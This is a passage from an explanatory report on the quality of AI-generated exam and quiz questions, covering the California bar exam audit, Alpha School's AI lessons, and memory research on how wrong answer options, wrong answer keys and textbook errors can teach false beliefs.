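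Pretesting should have given the AI questions an advantage, though, and they might have looked worse without it. Eleven of the 29 (38%) had been among the best performers in the November trial, compared with 24 of Kaplan's 117 (21%) and none of the first-year questions.

Relying on a single expert is a serious weakness, and the computer crashes during the exam probably made everyone's answers more erratic. But both problems affected all three sources, so they don't easily explain why one did so much worse.

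The subject matter could explain more. Four of the 14 AI questions on criminal law and procedure had negative discrimination, compared with none of the 15 that people wrote for the same subject. That counts against blaming the subject as a whole. But the AI questions were meant to cover topics that the first-year questions had left out, and those topics may be harder to write about.

ACS wrote the AI questions, ran the panels that reviewed them, analyzed the results and recommended which questions to score. The California State Auditor said that this created the appearance of influence over the whole process, and the State Bar acknowledged the risk of a perceived conflict of interest. The auditor recommended separating the roles, with good reason. But ACS's overlapping roles are a poor explanation for the 45%, because a contractor that wanted to protect its own work would have flagged fewer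 of its questions.

The case is fairly good evidence that this way of using ChatGPT produced weaker exam questions. It is much poorer evidence of what a careful team could have done with the same tool, or could do with a current model, since the questions date from late 2024. Their lower discrimination is consistent with the comparisons in medicine.

The auditor objected to how the State Bar used AI, not to the use of AI as such, which the report calls "not inherently problematic." The auditor also noted that California's Supreme Court had recommended looking into new technologies such as AI. But staff never told the executive director or the governing board that a contractor was using AI to write questions, the contract with ACS had no safeguards for such work, and nobody now at the State Bar can say who made the decision. Since November 2025, using AI to draft bar exam questions has required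 the board's approval.

### The State Bar's defense

The State Bar of California mainly argued that the exam still ranked people consistently. The 171 scored questions had a reliability of 0.89, above the desired minimum of 0.80. Reliability would have been 0.87 with all 200 questions, so removing 29 of them raised it slightly. The State Bar also said that its statistical targets were goals, not grounds for automatic removal, and that it needed some of the flagged questions to cover every subject. A hard question was not necessarily unfair, because the panel that recommended a passing score considered how many competent new lawyers would answer each question correctly.

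This is a reasonable defense of the exam as a whole but a weaker one of the AI questions. Only 23 of the 171 scored questions came from ChatGPT, and the other 148 could have kept reliability high even if those 23 had contributed little. High reliability also doesn't show that the answer keys were right, since, as the State Bar pointed out, a question with several correct options need not lower it. The similar discrimination averages for scored questions (0.18 for AI and 0.21 for Kaplan) were calculated after every question with negative discrimination had been removed.

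Seven flagged AI questions still counted toward the final score. They made up 4% of the multiple-choice score but only 2% of the total, because half the total came from essays and a practical task. That could matter to someone at the passing mark, but the questions were a small part of what went wrong that February.

The exam is better known for its pass rate, which rose from an estimated 36% to 65.3% because the State Bar changed the scoring, not because of the AI questions. Of the nearly 2,700 test takers who answered a survey question about technical problems, 57% reported that their computer froze and 53% that it crashed. To make up for such problems, the State Bar used a low passing score and had statisticians estimate scores for some blank answers. Together, these changes added 22 percentage points. Counting the higher of two essay marks instead of the average added 5.4 points, and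 replacing low scores on the practical task with better essay scores added 1.9.

In its reply to the audit in June 2026, the State Bar accepted all the recommendations. It disagreed with some findings but declined to say which, because it was suing the company that ran the exam software.

Unfair scoring is the only harm the audit can help assess. Test takers complained that some questions had typing errors or several correct answers. Nobody tested whether the exam left them with false beliefs about the law, but such beliefs are unlikely when people never see the answer key.

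### Alpha School

Learners have more to lose from a faulty question when it is part of a lesson. Alpha School is an American network of private schools where software teaches academic subjects for about two hours a day. The adults in the classroom, called guides, motivate students but don't plan lessons. Arshad (2026) reports in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day* that the software has also reached public schools in two states, Texas and South Carolina, where over 2,600 students use it.

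404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs* reports, based on leaked documents and former employees' accounts, that Alpha's AI generated faulty lesson plans. According to the company's documents, these sometimes did "more harm than good". WBUR's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026), which introduces an interview with 404 Media reporter Emanuel Maiberg, adds that the lessons gave students illogical multiple-choice questions.

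Alpha told WBUR that it "strongly disputes the inaccurate and misleading claims" about its technology, approach to AI and handling of students' privacy. It said its teaching was based on research and that it would keep improving, but it didn't discuss any particular lesson or question. In Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*, spokesperson Anna Davlantes says the company's learning scientists spend their days "poking holes in everything constantly". One of those scientists, Carl Hendrick, concedes that the model is "not perfect" but argues that many children in ordinary schools don't get a good teacher either. Alpha also told CNN that it hired learning scientists and other academic experts to develop its curriculum and assess the results.

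This reply has some merit. A company that checks its lessons properly will produce documents about bad ones, so such documents don't show that the lessons were unusually poor. The important figure is how many faults got past the checks. WBUR's summary suggests that some did, since students were given the illogical questions, but it doesn't give a number.

The closest thing to a count comes from a contractor's advertising. AE Studio's *Incept* describes 595 language lessons for grades 3 to 8 that the firm made for Alpha with OpenAI's GPT-5. The firm's software wrote more than a million questions, and automated checks rejected 93.5% of them, leaving 66,413. It isn't clear whether these are the lessons that 404 Media wrote about.

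The 93.5% is not an error rate, because the checks also covered matters such as difficulty and wording, and a strict filter can reject many sound questions. It also doesn't show that the remaining questions were right. AE Studio says that 94% of the content passed the final checks, but it doesn't say what happened to the other 6%, or how often a teacher who read the questions would have found a wrong answer key.

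AE Studio also reports that test scores rose by 17.8 percentage points in a trial with 21 students. Of the 19 whose results counted, 15 improved, one stayed the same and three did worse. The firm mentions no comparison group, so the gain could come partly from other teaching or from students having already taken a similar test. Even if the gain is real, students could still have picked up a few false facts from individual questions.

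Other results are less flattering but also inconclusive. Arshad reports that only 42% of Alpha's students met its goal of learning twice as fast in both math and reading. Alpha's leaders had predicted that 60% of students at an Arizona charter school using its model would be proficient in math after a year. Preliminary state results put the figure at 10%, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Faulty questions might have contributed to the gap, but so might too little teaching time, students who started far behind, or an overconfident forecast. Alpha's good results are just as hard to interpret. Andrew McEachin, who helped develop the tests that Alpha cites, told Scientific American that high scores may reflect who attends the school.

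None of these reports gives the share of Alpha's questions that had a wrong key, or compares students taught with faulty lessons with students who weren't. Alpha could fairly easily use its software to identify students who had answered a question before someone corrected it, then ask them a new question on the same point to see whether they still believed the wrong answer. That would be worth doing because shared software can give the same mistake to every student who reaches a lesson, even if Hendrick is right that it also lets a company update every classroom at once.

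## Can wrong answer options teach false facts?

People learn some false facts from the wrong options on a test, even when nobody tells them those options are right, but they usually learn more true facts from the same test. Psychologists measured both effects with questions written by people. The results should carry over fairly well to AI-generated questions with a correct answer key, because there is no obvious reason why a wrong option should do more or less harm when a model wrote it. It is less certain what the results imply about questions with a wrong key, because the researchers used correct ones.

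Recalling an answer on a test makes it easier to recall later, often more than rereading it does. Psychologists call this the testing effect. A review by Roediger and Karpicke (2006) describes an analysis of 35 classroom studies, 29 of which found that frequent testing improved final exam results.

The negative suggestion effect is the tendency to give or believe a wrong answer later because one saw it on a test. Every four-option question shows students three wrong answers. Remmers and Remmers coined the term in 1926 but did not find the effect themselves, as James and Storm (2025) point out in *Sorry, Am I Intruding?*. McClusky found it in 1934 with true/false tests and suggested feedback as a remedy.

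### An experiment with 36 passages

Roediger and Marsh (2005), in *The positive and negative consequences of multiple-choice testing*, measured the benefit and the harm in the same experiment. Students read 18 short nonfiction passages on topics such as science, geography, famous people and animals. They then took a multiple-choice test on those passages and on 18 others they had not read. Each question had two, four or six options, only one of them correct.

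The final test repeated the questions from the first test without the options and added questions about facts the first test had not covered. Roediger and Marsh told the students not to guess and to give only answers they were sure of. The table shows how often students gave the right answer and how often they gave one of the distractors (which memory researchers call lures).

| Answers on the final test | Not on the first test | Two options | Four options | Six options |
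|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, passage read | 40% | 67% | 61% | 61% |
| Correct, passage not read | 16% | 34% | 28% | 26% |
| Distractor, passage read | 4% | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| Distractor, passage not read | 6% | 9% | 13% | 15% |

The first column shows how students did on questions they had not seen before. They came up with some of the same wrong answers on their own, so the earlier test caused only the increase over 4% or 6%.

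For passages that students had read, four-option questions on the first test raised correct answers on the later test by 21 percentage points and wrong answers by 4. For passages they hadn't read, the increases were 12 and 7 points with four options, and 10 and 9 points with six. The first test therefore added more correct answers than wrong ones in every condition, but the difference was small when students hadn't read the passage and had many wrong options to choose from. A student who uses generated quizzes instead of reading the textbook may be in a similar position.

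These results are more convincing because students were told to answer only when they were sure, so a student who wrote down a distractor had probably come to believe it. Roediger and Karpicke think the figures underestimate the effect in schools, where students usually lose nothing by guessing.

However, the final test repeated the original questions, so it can show that students retained wrong answers but not that they acquired misconceptions.

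### Harder tests and longer delays

*The memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing* (Marsh, Roediger and colleagues, 2007) also concludes that the benefits outweigh the harm. The benefits appeared for questions about concepts as well as simple definitions, and for questions from the SAT II, a set of standardized subject tests, so they are less likely to be limited to trivia.

The harm from wrong answer options depends on how well students do on the first test. Butler, Marsh and colleagues (2006), in *When additional multiple-choice lures aid versus hinder later memory*, ran three experiments because earlier studies had disagreed about whether extra distractors help or harm. Extra distractors improved later recall when the first test was so easy that students almost always chose correctly. But when students made many mistakes, as they do on most real tests, the negative suggestion effect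 appeared and grew with the number of distractors.

Memory of false answers also fades. Fazio, Agarwal and colleagues (2010), in *Memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing on immediate and delayed tests*, tested people immediately and a week after they had studied. The delay reduced both the benefit of taking a multiple-choice test and the harm from its false options, but both effects were still present after a week, especially if the multiple-choice test had been delayed too. One likely reason is that delaying the multiple-choice test left less time to forget before the final one. An error that lasts a week could still be forgotten before the exam, or come up again in the next practice quiz.

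### Familiarity or faulty reasoning?

There are two main explanations of why students come to believe a wrong option. One is that a statement people have read before feels familiar, and they take the familiarity as a sign that it is true. If so, even a student who rejects a wrong option is at some risk of believing it later.

Several experiments in Roediger and Karpicke's review support this explanation. In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino found that people judged statements they had read repeatedly as more likely to be true than new ones, whether or not they were true. In 1989, Toppino and Brochin found that students rated false statements from an earlier true/false test as truer than similar false statements they hadn't seen. Toppino and Luipersbeck found the same effect for wrong options on multiple-choice tests in 1993. Similarly, people who have read misspelled words are more likely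 to misspell them later, so grading may make a teacher's own spelling worse.

The other explanation is that students reason their way to a wrong option, choose it, and later remember their choice. For example, a student might reason that Jupiter must have the most moons because it is the largest planet. Marsh and colleagues favor this explanation over the one based on familiarity. Marsh, Agarwal and Roediger likewise say in *Memorial Consequences of Answering SAT II Questions* that the harm arises when students select a wrong option and then believe it was correct.

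Butler and colleagues found harm only when students made many mistakes, even though an easy test shows students just as many distractors as a hard one. If familiarity with the distractors were enough to cause harm, easy tests should have caused some too. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment in which extra distractors helped used lists of unrelated words, while the other two experiments used facts from prose.

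Second, reading an option without choosing it seems to do little to help students recall it later. Cantor, Eslick and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple-choice tests stabilize access to marginal knowledge*, asked students general knowledge questions, gave them some of the same questions in multiple-choice form, and then asked again without options. In the first experiment, which had no feedback, students who had not chosen the correct answer on the multiple-choice test gave it on the final test only about 1% of the time. This evidence is indirect because it concerns correct answers rather than wrong options, but in both cases the student has read an option without choosing it.

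Third, the errors become rarer with time. Fazio and colleagues found that the false answers declined along with the correct ones, and they argue that both depend on recollection of the earlier test. If familiarity were the main cause, the errors might last or even increase as students forgot where they had met the wrong answer.

The two explanations may each be right about a different task. Toppino's students judged statements in front of them, while the students in the later experiments had to produce an answer from memory. Vague familiarity could raise a truth rating without being enough to bring "Jupiter" to mind. For someone learning from a quiz, choosing a wrong option is probably more dangerous than merely reading one, though reading one probably affects more people.

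### Before the lesson or after it

The order of testing and studying also matters, so which options students choose can't be the whole explanation. Across three experiments, James and Storm had 408 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, read one passage about Joan of Arc and one about Machu Picchu. Each student took a true/false test before reading one passage and after reading the other. The false statements differed from true ones by a word or short phrase. For example, some students read on the test that Joan took a vow of silence, when the passage said chastity.

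After a five-minute puzzle, the students answered questions about both passages from memory. James and Storm counted how often students gave the specific false detail from the test, such as "silence", and how often they gave it when the fact had not been on their test.

| What students saw after each true/false answer | False statement seen before reading | False statement seen after reading | Fact not tested |
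|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% | 19% | 3% |
| Whether the statement was true or false | 8% | 15% | 2–3% |
| Whether it was true or false, and the correct fact | 2% | 4% | 2% |

False statements did more harm after the lesson than before it, even though students who had read the passage were better at spotting them. If people learned false facts only by accepting false statements, the statements should have done more harm before the lesson.

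One simple explanation is that students who took the test first then read the correct facts in the passage. James and Storm doubt that this fully explains the difference, because in the third experiment students who took the test after reading also saw the correct fact last, and there was still a difference. They suggest that people are more skeptical during a test on something they haven't studied, or remember later that they were only guessing, but the experiments didn't test these ideas directly. The difference in the third experiment is weak evidence, since it was only 4% against 2% and one of the researchers' own statistical measures slightly favored no difference.

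Many practice quizzes come after the lesson, so the column with the higher figures is often the relevant one. Even there, the overall effect on memory was not harmful. In the first experiment, without feedback, students recalled the correct fact 50% of the time when they had seen a false version of it and 46% when they had seen no question about it. Reading "silence" probably reminded some of them of "chastity".

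### Correct feedback as a remedy

The most effective remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to tell students the right answer. Butler and Roediger (2008) tested this in *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects*. People studied passages and took a multiple-choice test with immediate feedback, delayed feedback or none. On a later test without options, they gave more correct answers and fewer of the original wrong options after either kind of feedback than after none.

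Knowing only that an answer was wrong may not help much. In James and Storm's experiments, seeing "true" or "false" after each response was associated with a drop from 19% to 15% in false details from tests taken after reading, but the two figures come from different groups of students and chance could explain the drop. When students also saw the correct fact, the figure was 4%, a much larger drop than chance would be likely to produce. An older experiment in Roediger and Karpicke's review is consistent with this. Brown, Schilling and Hockensmith exposed people to misinformation after a test and found that it made their later answers worse, in some cases even when the researchers had said it was false.

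If a teacher discovers after a quiz that question 7 was faulty, announcing the error will correct the scores, but telling students that Saturn, not Jupiter, has the most moons will probably do more for their memory.

Marsh and Cantor (2014), in *Learning from the Test*, compare several ways to limit the harm, including changing the number and plausibility of the wrong options. They conclude that the best way is to make sure students learn the correct answers after the test, and they call for more research in real classrooms. Most of the experiments described here used university students and short tests, and a student who hurries through a quiz at home may not read the feedback.

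### Weak distractors teach less and measure less

If students mostly learn the wrong answers they choose, a wrong option that nobody would choose should teach few false facts. This is a small point in favor of AI-generated questions, which often have implausible wrong options, though many human-written questions have the same weakness. Faculty Focus, a publication about college teaching, describes an analysis of almost 1,200 multiple-choice questions from 16 undergraduate courses. The most common problem was wrong options that fewer than 5% of test takers selected.

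Absurd distractors also make the right answer easier to guess. If two of the three distractors in a four-option question are absurd, a student who doesn't know the answer is less likely to learn a false fact but twice as likely to guess correctly, so the score gives the teacher less information about what the student knows.

The two-option questions in Roediger and Marsh's experiment are a rough model of questions with weak distractors. On passages they hadn't read, students later gave more correct answers after two-option questions than after four-option questions (34% against 28%) and gave a distractor as their answer less often (9% against 13%). Weak distractors are therefore a more serious fault in an exam than in a practice quiz.

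Implausible distractors have a drawback, because a plausible one can make students think about why it is wrong. A student who has to rule out Saturn's moons Rhea and Mimas before choosing Titan as the largest may remember more about all three, while one who sees Titan next to three options that aren't moons recalls nothing useful. If students will see correct feedback, plausible distractors are probably worth the risk of teaching false facts.

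### When the feedback is wrong

The experiments so far used questions with a correct answer key. In WashU's *For better multiple-choice tests, avoid tricky questions, study finds* (2018), Butler warns that a badly formed question can reinforce memory of the wrong options, but the warning is about the format of questions whose answers are known.

When the answer key is wrong, feedback that would normally correct a student's error confirms it instead, as happened with Ben. The same feedback also presents the false answer as correct to students who would never have chosen it, so weak distractors do not protect them.

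Butler and Roediger's result suggests that false feedback would also change what people remember, but this inference needs some support. Correct feedback might work so well partly because it is true and fits with what students have read or half remember, an advantage that false feedback would lack.

Cantor and colleagues produced some relevant evidence while studying whether multiple-choice tests help people recover facts they had learned but couldn't recall. To separate this from new learning, they used some questions about real facts and others about things that earlier researchers had invented. One real question was which open-air theater was home to Shakespeare's company (the Globe). Its invented counterpart was about "Baruch's theatrical company" and had "Roche" as its key. The invented questions had no true answers, so each key was chosen arbitrarily from the five options.

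In the second experiment, 48 students at Duke University took a multiple-choice test with both kinds of question. They then saw the key for five seconds for half the questions, and a message that there was no feedback for the rest. They answered some questions again without options immediately afterwards, and others two days later. The table shows the results for the invented questions.

| Answer given to invented questions | Immediately | After 48 hours |
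|---|---|---|
| The key, without feedback | 3% | 2% |
| Any of the four distractors, without feedback | 14% | 7% |
| The key, with feedback | 40% | 10% |
| Any of the four distractors, with feedback | 5% | 4% |

Without feedback, the correct answer was no more memorable than any other option. Students gave it 3% of the time and gave each wrong option about 3.5% of the time on average. With five seconds of feedback, they gave the correct answer 40% of the time. Two days later this had dropped to 10%, which was still five times as high as without feedback.

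Cantor and colleagues compared questions about real facts with invented ones, looking only at questions that a student had failed to answer at the start. For real questions, feedback raised correct answers on the immediate test from 49% to 81%, a gain of 32 percentage points. For invented ones, the gain was 37 points. After two days, the gains were 12 points for real questions and 8 for invented ones, and the researchers found no significant difference in how much feedback helped. Students seem to have learned the marked answer about equally well whether or not it was true.

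This supports the idea that a wrong answer key can teach a false answer, at least to someone who doesn't know the true one. If a class of 30 behaved like the Duke students, about three would give the false answer two days after seeing it marked as correct, compared with fewer than one if they had seen the question without feedback. The number could be higher if the students also read a persuasive explanation or kept practicing with the same question, and lower if the next lesson corrected the mistake or they barely looked at the feedback.

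Feedback also reduced how often students gave any of the other options, from 14% to 5% on the immediate test. In a question with a wrong key, the true answer is often among those other options. A wrong key could therefore make the false answer easier to remember and also make students less likely to give the true one.

The second kind of harm could also occur when the answer marked as correct is true but another option is too. A student who chooses 8 as a factor of 24, but sees only 6 marked as correct, might wrongly conclude that 8 is not a factor.

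The invented questions are probably not equivalent to questions with a wrong key. Recalling an answer isn't the same as believing it, and a student could type "Roche" because the computer had given that answer before. The invented facts also had no connection to anything the students knew. After two days with feedback, they still answered 51% of the real questions correctly, because they had already half known many of the answers. A false key that fits an existing belief might be remembered longer than "Roche" was. "Jupiter" could be such a key, since many people know that it is the largest planet. A false key that conflicts with what students know might be forgotten sooner or rejected immediately.

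The experiment's questions had no right answers, so it also can't show what would happen to Ana, who knew that Saturn had the most moons and was marked wrong. To study her case, researchers would have to let people learn a fact, check that they knew it, and then tell some of them that a false answer was correct. None of the experiments described here did this.

James and Storm's materials would suit such a test. Students could read that Joan of Arc took a vow of chastity, answer a question about it, and then see feedback giving either "chastity" or "silence" as the correct answer. A week later, the researchers could ask what she had vowed, along with a new question that only someone who believed in the vow of silence would get wrong. They would have to give everyone the correct answer at the end.

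## Do errors in teaching materials cause misconceptions?

People who read a false statement sometimes repeat it later as fact, even if they knew the truth beforehand. There is much less evidence that a particular error in a textbook has given its readers a misconception.

Showing that teaching materials contain errors is different from showing that learners repeat those errors or reason from them. If a textbook wrongly says that Jupiter has the most moons, that shows only that the book contains an error. One student who reads it might merely repeat the claim, while another might reason from it. To attribute either outcome to the book, a researcher would also need to know what similar students believed after reading a correct one.

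### What textbook audits can show

Surveys of science textbooks used in secondary schools in England and Wales found an average of one earth science error or misconception per page. The surveys covered 29 textbooks or series (51 texts), along with syllabuses and exams, and identified more than 500 misconceptions. The worst areas were sedimentary rocks, earthquakes and the Earth's structure, and plate tectonics.

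Many of the misconceptions in textbooks are also common among college students and science teachers, so the books may well reinforce them. But the misconceptions could also cause the errors, since textbook authors were once students and may put their own misconceptions into print. To test whether the errors cause misconceptions, researchers would have to compare students whose book contained an error with similar students whose book didn't.

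Audits can also overcount errors. In *Policing The Textbook Police*, the geologist Steven Dutch reviewed a critics' list of 29 alleged textbook errors and judged only three of the criticisms both correct and significant. That is one person's opinion, but it illustrates how heavily error counts depend on the reviewer, just as counts of wrong answer keys do.

Some errors seem more dangerous than others because they make students invent a reason for something false. *Error carried forward* (Marshall, 2022) describes an exam question for 13- and 14-year-olds about a compass next to a current-carrying coil of wire. The needle moves while there is an iron core in the coil and stops moving when a scientist removes the core, and students must explain why. In reality, the coil would still be a magnet without the core, though a weaker one, so students have to make up a reason why it wouldn't be. However,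 nobody checked what the students believed afterwards.

### A diagram that should have misled students

Textbooks often draw the Earth's orbit at an angle, which makes a nearly circular path look like a long oval. *'Easier to Address' Earth Science Misconceptions* (Kirkby, 2008) links the belief in a strongly elliptical orbit to these drawings. The tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, and the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, but a student who took the oval literally might conclude that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun.

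This account is plausible, but Lee (2010) found little support for it in *How different variants of orbit diagrams influence student explanations of the seasons*, which compared students' written explanations across several versions of the diagram. Stretching the orbit had no apparent effect, even on students who already believed that it was elongated. Other features, such as shading and overlapping shapes, could influence the explanations, but their effect depended on what else was in the picture.

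Lee's result doesn't rule out textbooks as a cause. Students who have seen oval orbits for years may have already learned whatever they would from such drawings, so seeing one more would change little. But the result is a reason not to assume that a picture caused a mistake just because the two look alike.

### False rules from correct textbooks

The best evidence that textbooks can shape faulty reasoning comes from books whose contents are correct. In *Children learn spurious associations in their math textbooks*, Braithwaite and Siegler (2018) studied which fraction problems children practice. In textbooks, equal denominators are common in addition problems but rare in multiplication problems. A child who doesn't understand the procedures may treat equal denominators as a signal to keep the denominator. This works for 3/5 + 1/5, which is 4/5, but for 3/5 × 1/5 it gives 3/5 instead of 3/25.

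Children do seem to have more difficulty multiplying fractions with equal denominators. Siegler and Pyke (2013) found that sixth and eighth graders solved 58% of multiplication problems with unequal denominators but only 37% of those with equal ones, although the standard procedure is the same. There is no obvious reason why equal denominators should make multiplication harder, so lack of practice is a reasonable explanation. Babari and colleagues replicated Braithwaite and Siegler's finding in 2026. Tian, Braithwaite and Siegler found that students also did better on the types of decimal problem that appeared more often in three leading US textbook series.

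A false rule is closer to a misconception than a remembered false fact is, because the child applies the rule to new problems. Checking every answer in a quiz therefore isn't enough, since students could learn a false rule from questions with no errors if a model keeps producing the same few patterns. Whether this happens with generated quizzes is unknown.

### False facts in stories

Psychologists have stronger evidence about isolated false facts, because they can decide who reads them in an experiment. In *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003), people read short stories that mentioned facts about the real world, some of them wrong, and took a general knowledge test after a short delay. *Facts from Fiction* (Houts, 2021) illustrates the method with a story in which a character has sailed across "the Atlantic Ocean, the largest ocean in the world". Another version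 correctly names the Pacific, and a neutral one doesn't name the ocean.

People who had read a false version of a fact were more likely to give the false answer and less likely to give the right one. Reading the stories repeatedly increased the effect. The effect remained after a week, when it was strongest for facts that had also been on the first test. This is a concern for practice quizzes, since students often answer the same question several times.

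The readers knew they were using information from the stories, but reading a false fact also made them more likely to think they had known it before the experiment. If the same happens with a quiz, telling students later that it was unreliable may not help much, because some will no longer connect the false fact with the quiz.

Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, used broader claims, such as that seat belts save lives. They gave 28 Northwestern University students a 19-page story in which characters discussed 16 such claims. Each student read half of the claims in a true version and half in a false one. After seven and a half minutes of puzzles, the students judged whether statements about the claims were true in everyday life. Another 28 students did the same after reading an unrelated story.

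| What the students had read | Wrong judgments |
|---|---|
| The false version of the claim | 29.4% |
| The true version of the claim | 14.5% |
| An unrelated story | 14.5% |

Reading a false claim doubled the error rate, while reading a true one made no difference. The facts were well known enough that a separate group of students, shown both versions of each claim, picked the true one 92% of the time. The students who read the story were told to answer for everyday life, which makes it less likely that they were just reporting what the story said.

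The 15-percentage-point increase amounts to about one additional mistake for every seven false claims a student read. Students were tested only minutes after reading, and the characters in this experiment gave reasons for what they said. An AI-generated explanation of a wrong answer key also gives reasons, but an answer key alone does not.

Errors in lessons may affect learners more or less than errors in fiction do. Rapp and colleagues chose fiction partly because readers ought to be more skeptical of a story than of a textbook. If they are, false statements in a textbook could do more harm. But a student who is studying may pay closer attention to the facts and notice more of the errors. Most of these experiments used university students, but Fazio and Marsh (2008) found that children also learn false facts from stories, and that older children learn more of them than younger ones.

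### Does it help to know the right answer?

*Creating illusions of knowledge* (Fazio, Barber and colleagues, 2013) is the closest study to the case of Ana, who knew about Saturn before the quiz marked her wrong. The researchers asked people general knowledge questions and, two weeks later, gave them stories with errors, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb. On a later test, people gave the false answers even to questions they had first answered correctly, including those they had answered with the highest confidence. The stories had as much effect on facts people had known as on facts they hadn't.

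This makes it more likely that a wrong answer key can mislead a student like Ana. But she is more likely to notice the conflict than someone reading a story, because the quiz contradicts her directly, while a reader can pass over a false detail without comparing it with anything.

Reading the right answer shortly before seeing an error seems to help. In the experiments reported in *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors*, studying the correct answers a few minutes before reading misleading stories gave people some protection, but recalling the answers did not. The protection is probably incomplete, since James and Storm's students picked up false details from a test they took after reading the correct passage.

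General warnings have worked badly. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio warned students that the stories they read might contain errors, but this didn't reduce false answers. Easier stories, meant to leave readers more attention for spotting errors, didn't help either. The effect shrank only when students had to mark errors as they read, and even then it didn't disappear.

Rapp and colleagues got a similar result by asking 28 more students to correct the text with a pencil. These students misjudged 18.5% of the false claims and 14.1% of the true ones, so the gap fell from about 15 percentage points to 4. The apparent improvement is large, but the study was small, and the difference between the two gaps was significant in only one of three statistical tests.

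The students corrected only about half of the false claims. They later misjudged 11% of the claims they had corrected and 26% of those they had missed. Correcting a claim may have protected them from misjudging it later, but they were also more likely to correct the claims they knew most about. Either way, a disclaimer that "AI can make mistakes" probably helps students less than a task that requires them to check each answer.

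Houts found that readers were more likely to repeat small, plausible errors, such as calling Saturn the largest planet, than absurd ones, such as calling Pluto the largest. She also began some stories with two absurd statements to make the narrator seem unreliable. This didn't clearly protect readers from a later false statement, but it did make them learn less from a later true one. An obviously broken question could therefore also reduce learning from the good questions that follow, if it leads students to distrust them.

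### From a false fact to a false conclusion

*Inferring facts from fiction* (Butler, Dennis and Marsh, 2012) tested conclusions that the stories never stated. To reach them, readers had to combine a reference in one sentence with another in a later sentence. This went further than checking whether readers repeated "Atlantic" on a test, because repeating an answer is not a misconception.

Suppose that one sentence says that Jupiter has the most moons. A later one says that the Huygens probe landed on a moon of the planet with the most moons. A reader could infer that Huygens landed on a moon of Jupiter, although it really landed on Titan, which belongs to Saturn. (This example is invented.)

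The readers in the experiment drew such conclusions, true or false, and later gave them as answers to general knowledge questions. They did so whether the two references were adjacent or many sentences apart. A false statement can therefore lead readers to other false beliefs that appear nowhere in the text, and a teacher who corrects only the original sentence might never discover them.

Even so, the stories supplied both pieces of information needed for each conclusion. Chloe would have to take a general rule from an explanation and apply it days or weeks later to planets that the quiz never mentioned. The fraction research shows that children can carry a false rule from their practice problems to new ones, but that research doesn't involve a false statement. No study described here shows an error in a lesson leading to a false belief that students then use on new problems.

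### Why a correction may not last

A correction doesn't erase what a person has learned. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) describes a theory that tries to explain this, called the Knowledge Revision Components framework. It holds that information stays in long-term memory once it is stored there. After a correction, the old idea and the new one compete, and the person answers with whichever comes to mind more strongly. The person is more likely to answer with the new idea if they think of both at the same time and link the new one to a good explanation.

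In *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, Butler, Fazio and Marsh asked people science questions, had them rate their confidence in their answers, and showed them the correct answers. People were more likely to correct the errors they had been most confident about, perhaps because being wrong surprised them. This was still true a week later, but when people had forgotten a correction, they were more likely to repeat their original error if they had been confident in it.

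A correction right after a faulty quiz may thus seem to work and then wear off. The risk is probably greater for Chloe than for Ben, because an explanation that makes sense makes her more confident in the wrong answer. A teacher could check by asking the question again a week or two later.

### Stating the false idea and explaining why it is wrong

A refutation text states a common false idea, says that it is wrong, and gives the correct idea, often with an explanation. One for Chloe might read:

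> You can't tell how many moons a planet has from its size alone. You may think Jupiter has the most because it is the largest planet, but Saturn is smaller and has more known moons. Mars is smaller than Earth but has two moons to Earth's one.

Unlike a bare correction, this text also addresses Chloe's rule about size.

Danielson and colleagues combined 71 articles, with 10,265 participants, that compared refutation texts with other texts, mostly on scientific topics. Refutation texts increased accurate beliefs by 0.37 standard deviations and reduced inaccurate ones by 0.38. An effect of 0.37 means that the average reader of a refutation text would do better than about 64% of those who read another text. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022), an earlier analysis of 44 comparisons, found a similar effect of 0.41.

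The effects behind these averages vary widely. For accurate beliefs, Danielson and colleagues give a 95% prediction interval of −0.53 to 1.26, the range in which the effect in a new study would probably fall. If the effects are normally distributed, refutation texts would give no advantage, or do worse than the alternative, in roughly one setting in five. The researchers tested many possible reasons for the variation, including the subject, the wording and the readers' age, and none explained it. Measured by the change in beliefs from before reading to after, the benefit was statistically significant for college students but not for elementary or secondary students. But the difference between the age groups wasn't significant, so there may be too little evidence about children.

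Most of this research concerns false ideas that people already had, such as common beliefs about forces or the seasons. A false fact that a student learned from one quiz last week should be easier to correct, because the student has had less time to connect it with other ideas. In *Well-Organised Misunderstanding*, Carl Hendrick of Alpha School describes the psychologist Michelene Chi's distinction between isolated false beliefs, such as that the heart adds oxygen to the blood, and flawed models of how something works. Directly contradicting an isolated belief often corrects it, but a flawed model is harder to change. In Chi's research, readers correctly revised 71% of 31 false beliefs when the text contradicted them directly, which left nine uncorrected.

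### When studying mistakes helps

Research on erroneous worked examples, which are solutions with deliberate errors, suggests that false material is not always harmful. In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2012) divided 208 middle school students into two groups. One group had to find, explain and correct a fictional student's errors in decimal problems. The errors came from common misconceptions, such as thinking that 0.25 is larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7. The other group solved equivalent problems and received feedback.

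The two groups did about equally well on a test immediately afterwards. A week later, the students who had worked on the errors scored 0.62 standard deviations higher, which puts their average student ahead of about 73% of the other group. They were also better at judging whether their own answers were right.

The comparison was with solving problems. In experiments that instead used correct solutions as the comparison, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2009) and Siegler and Chen (2008) found that students who explained both correct and incorrect solutions learned more than students who explained only correct ones.

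Erroneous examples don't always improve learning. *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning* reports an experiment in which adding them to a fractions tutoring program didn't help the undergraduates who used it. Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues (2019), in *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, found that students who worked with erroneous examples learned more than those who solved ordinary problems, but were also more confused and frustrated.

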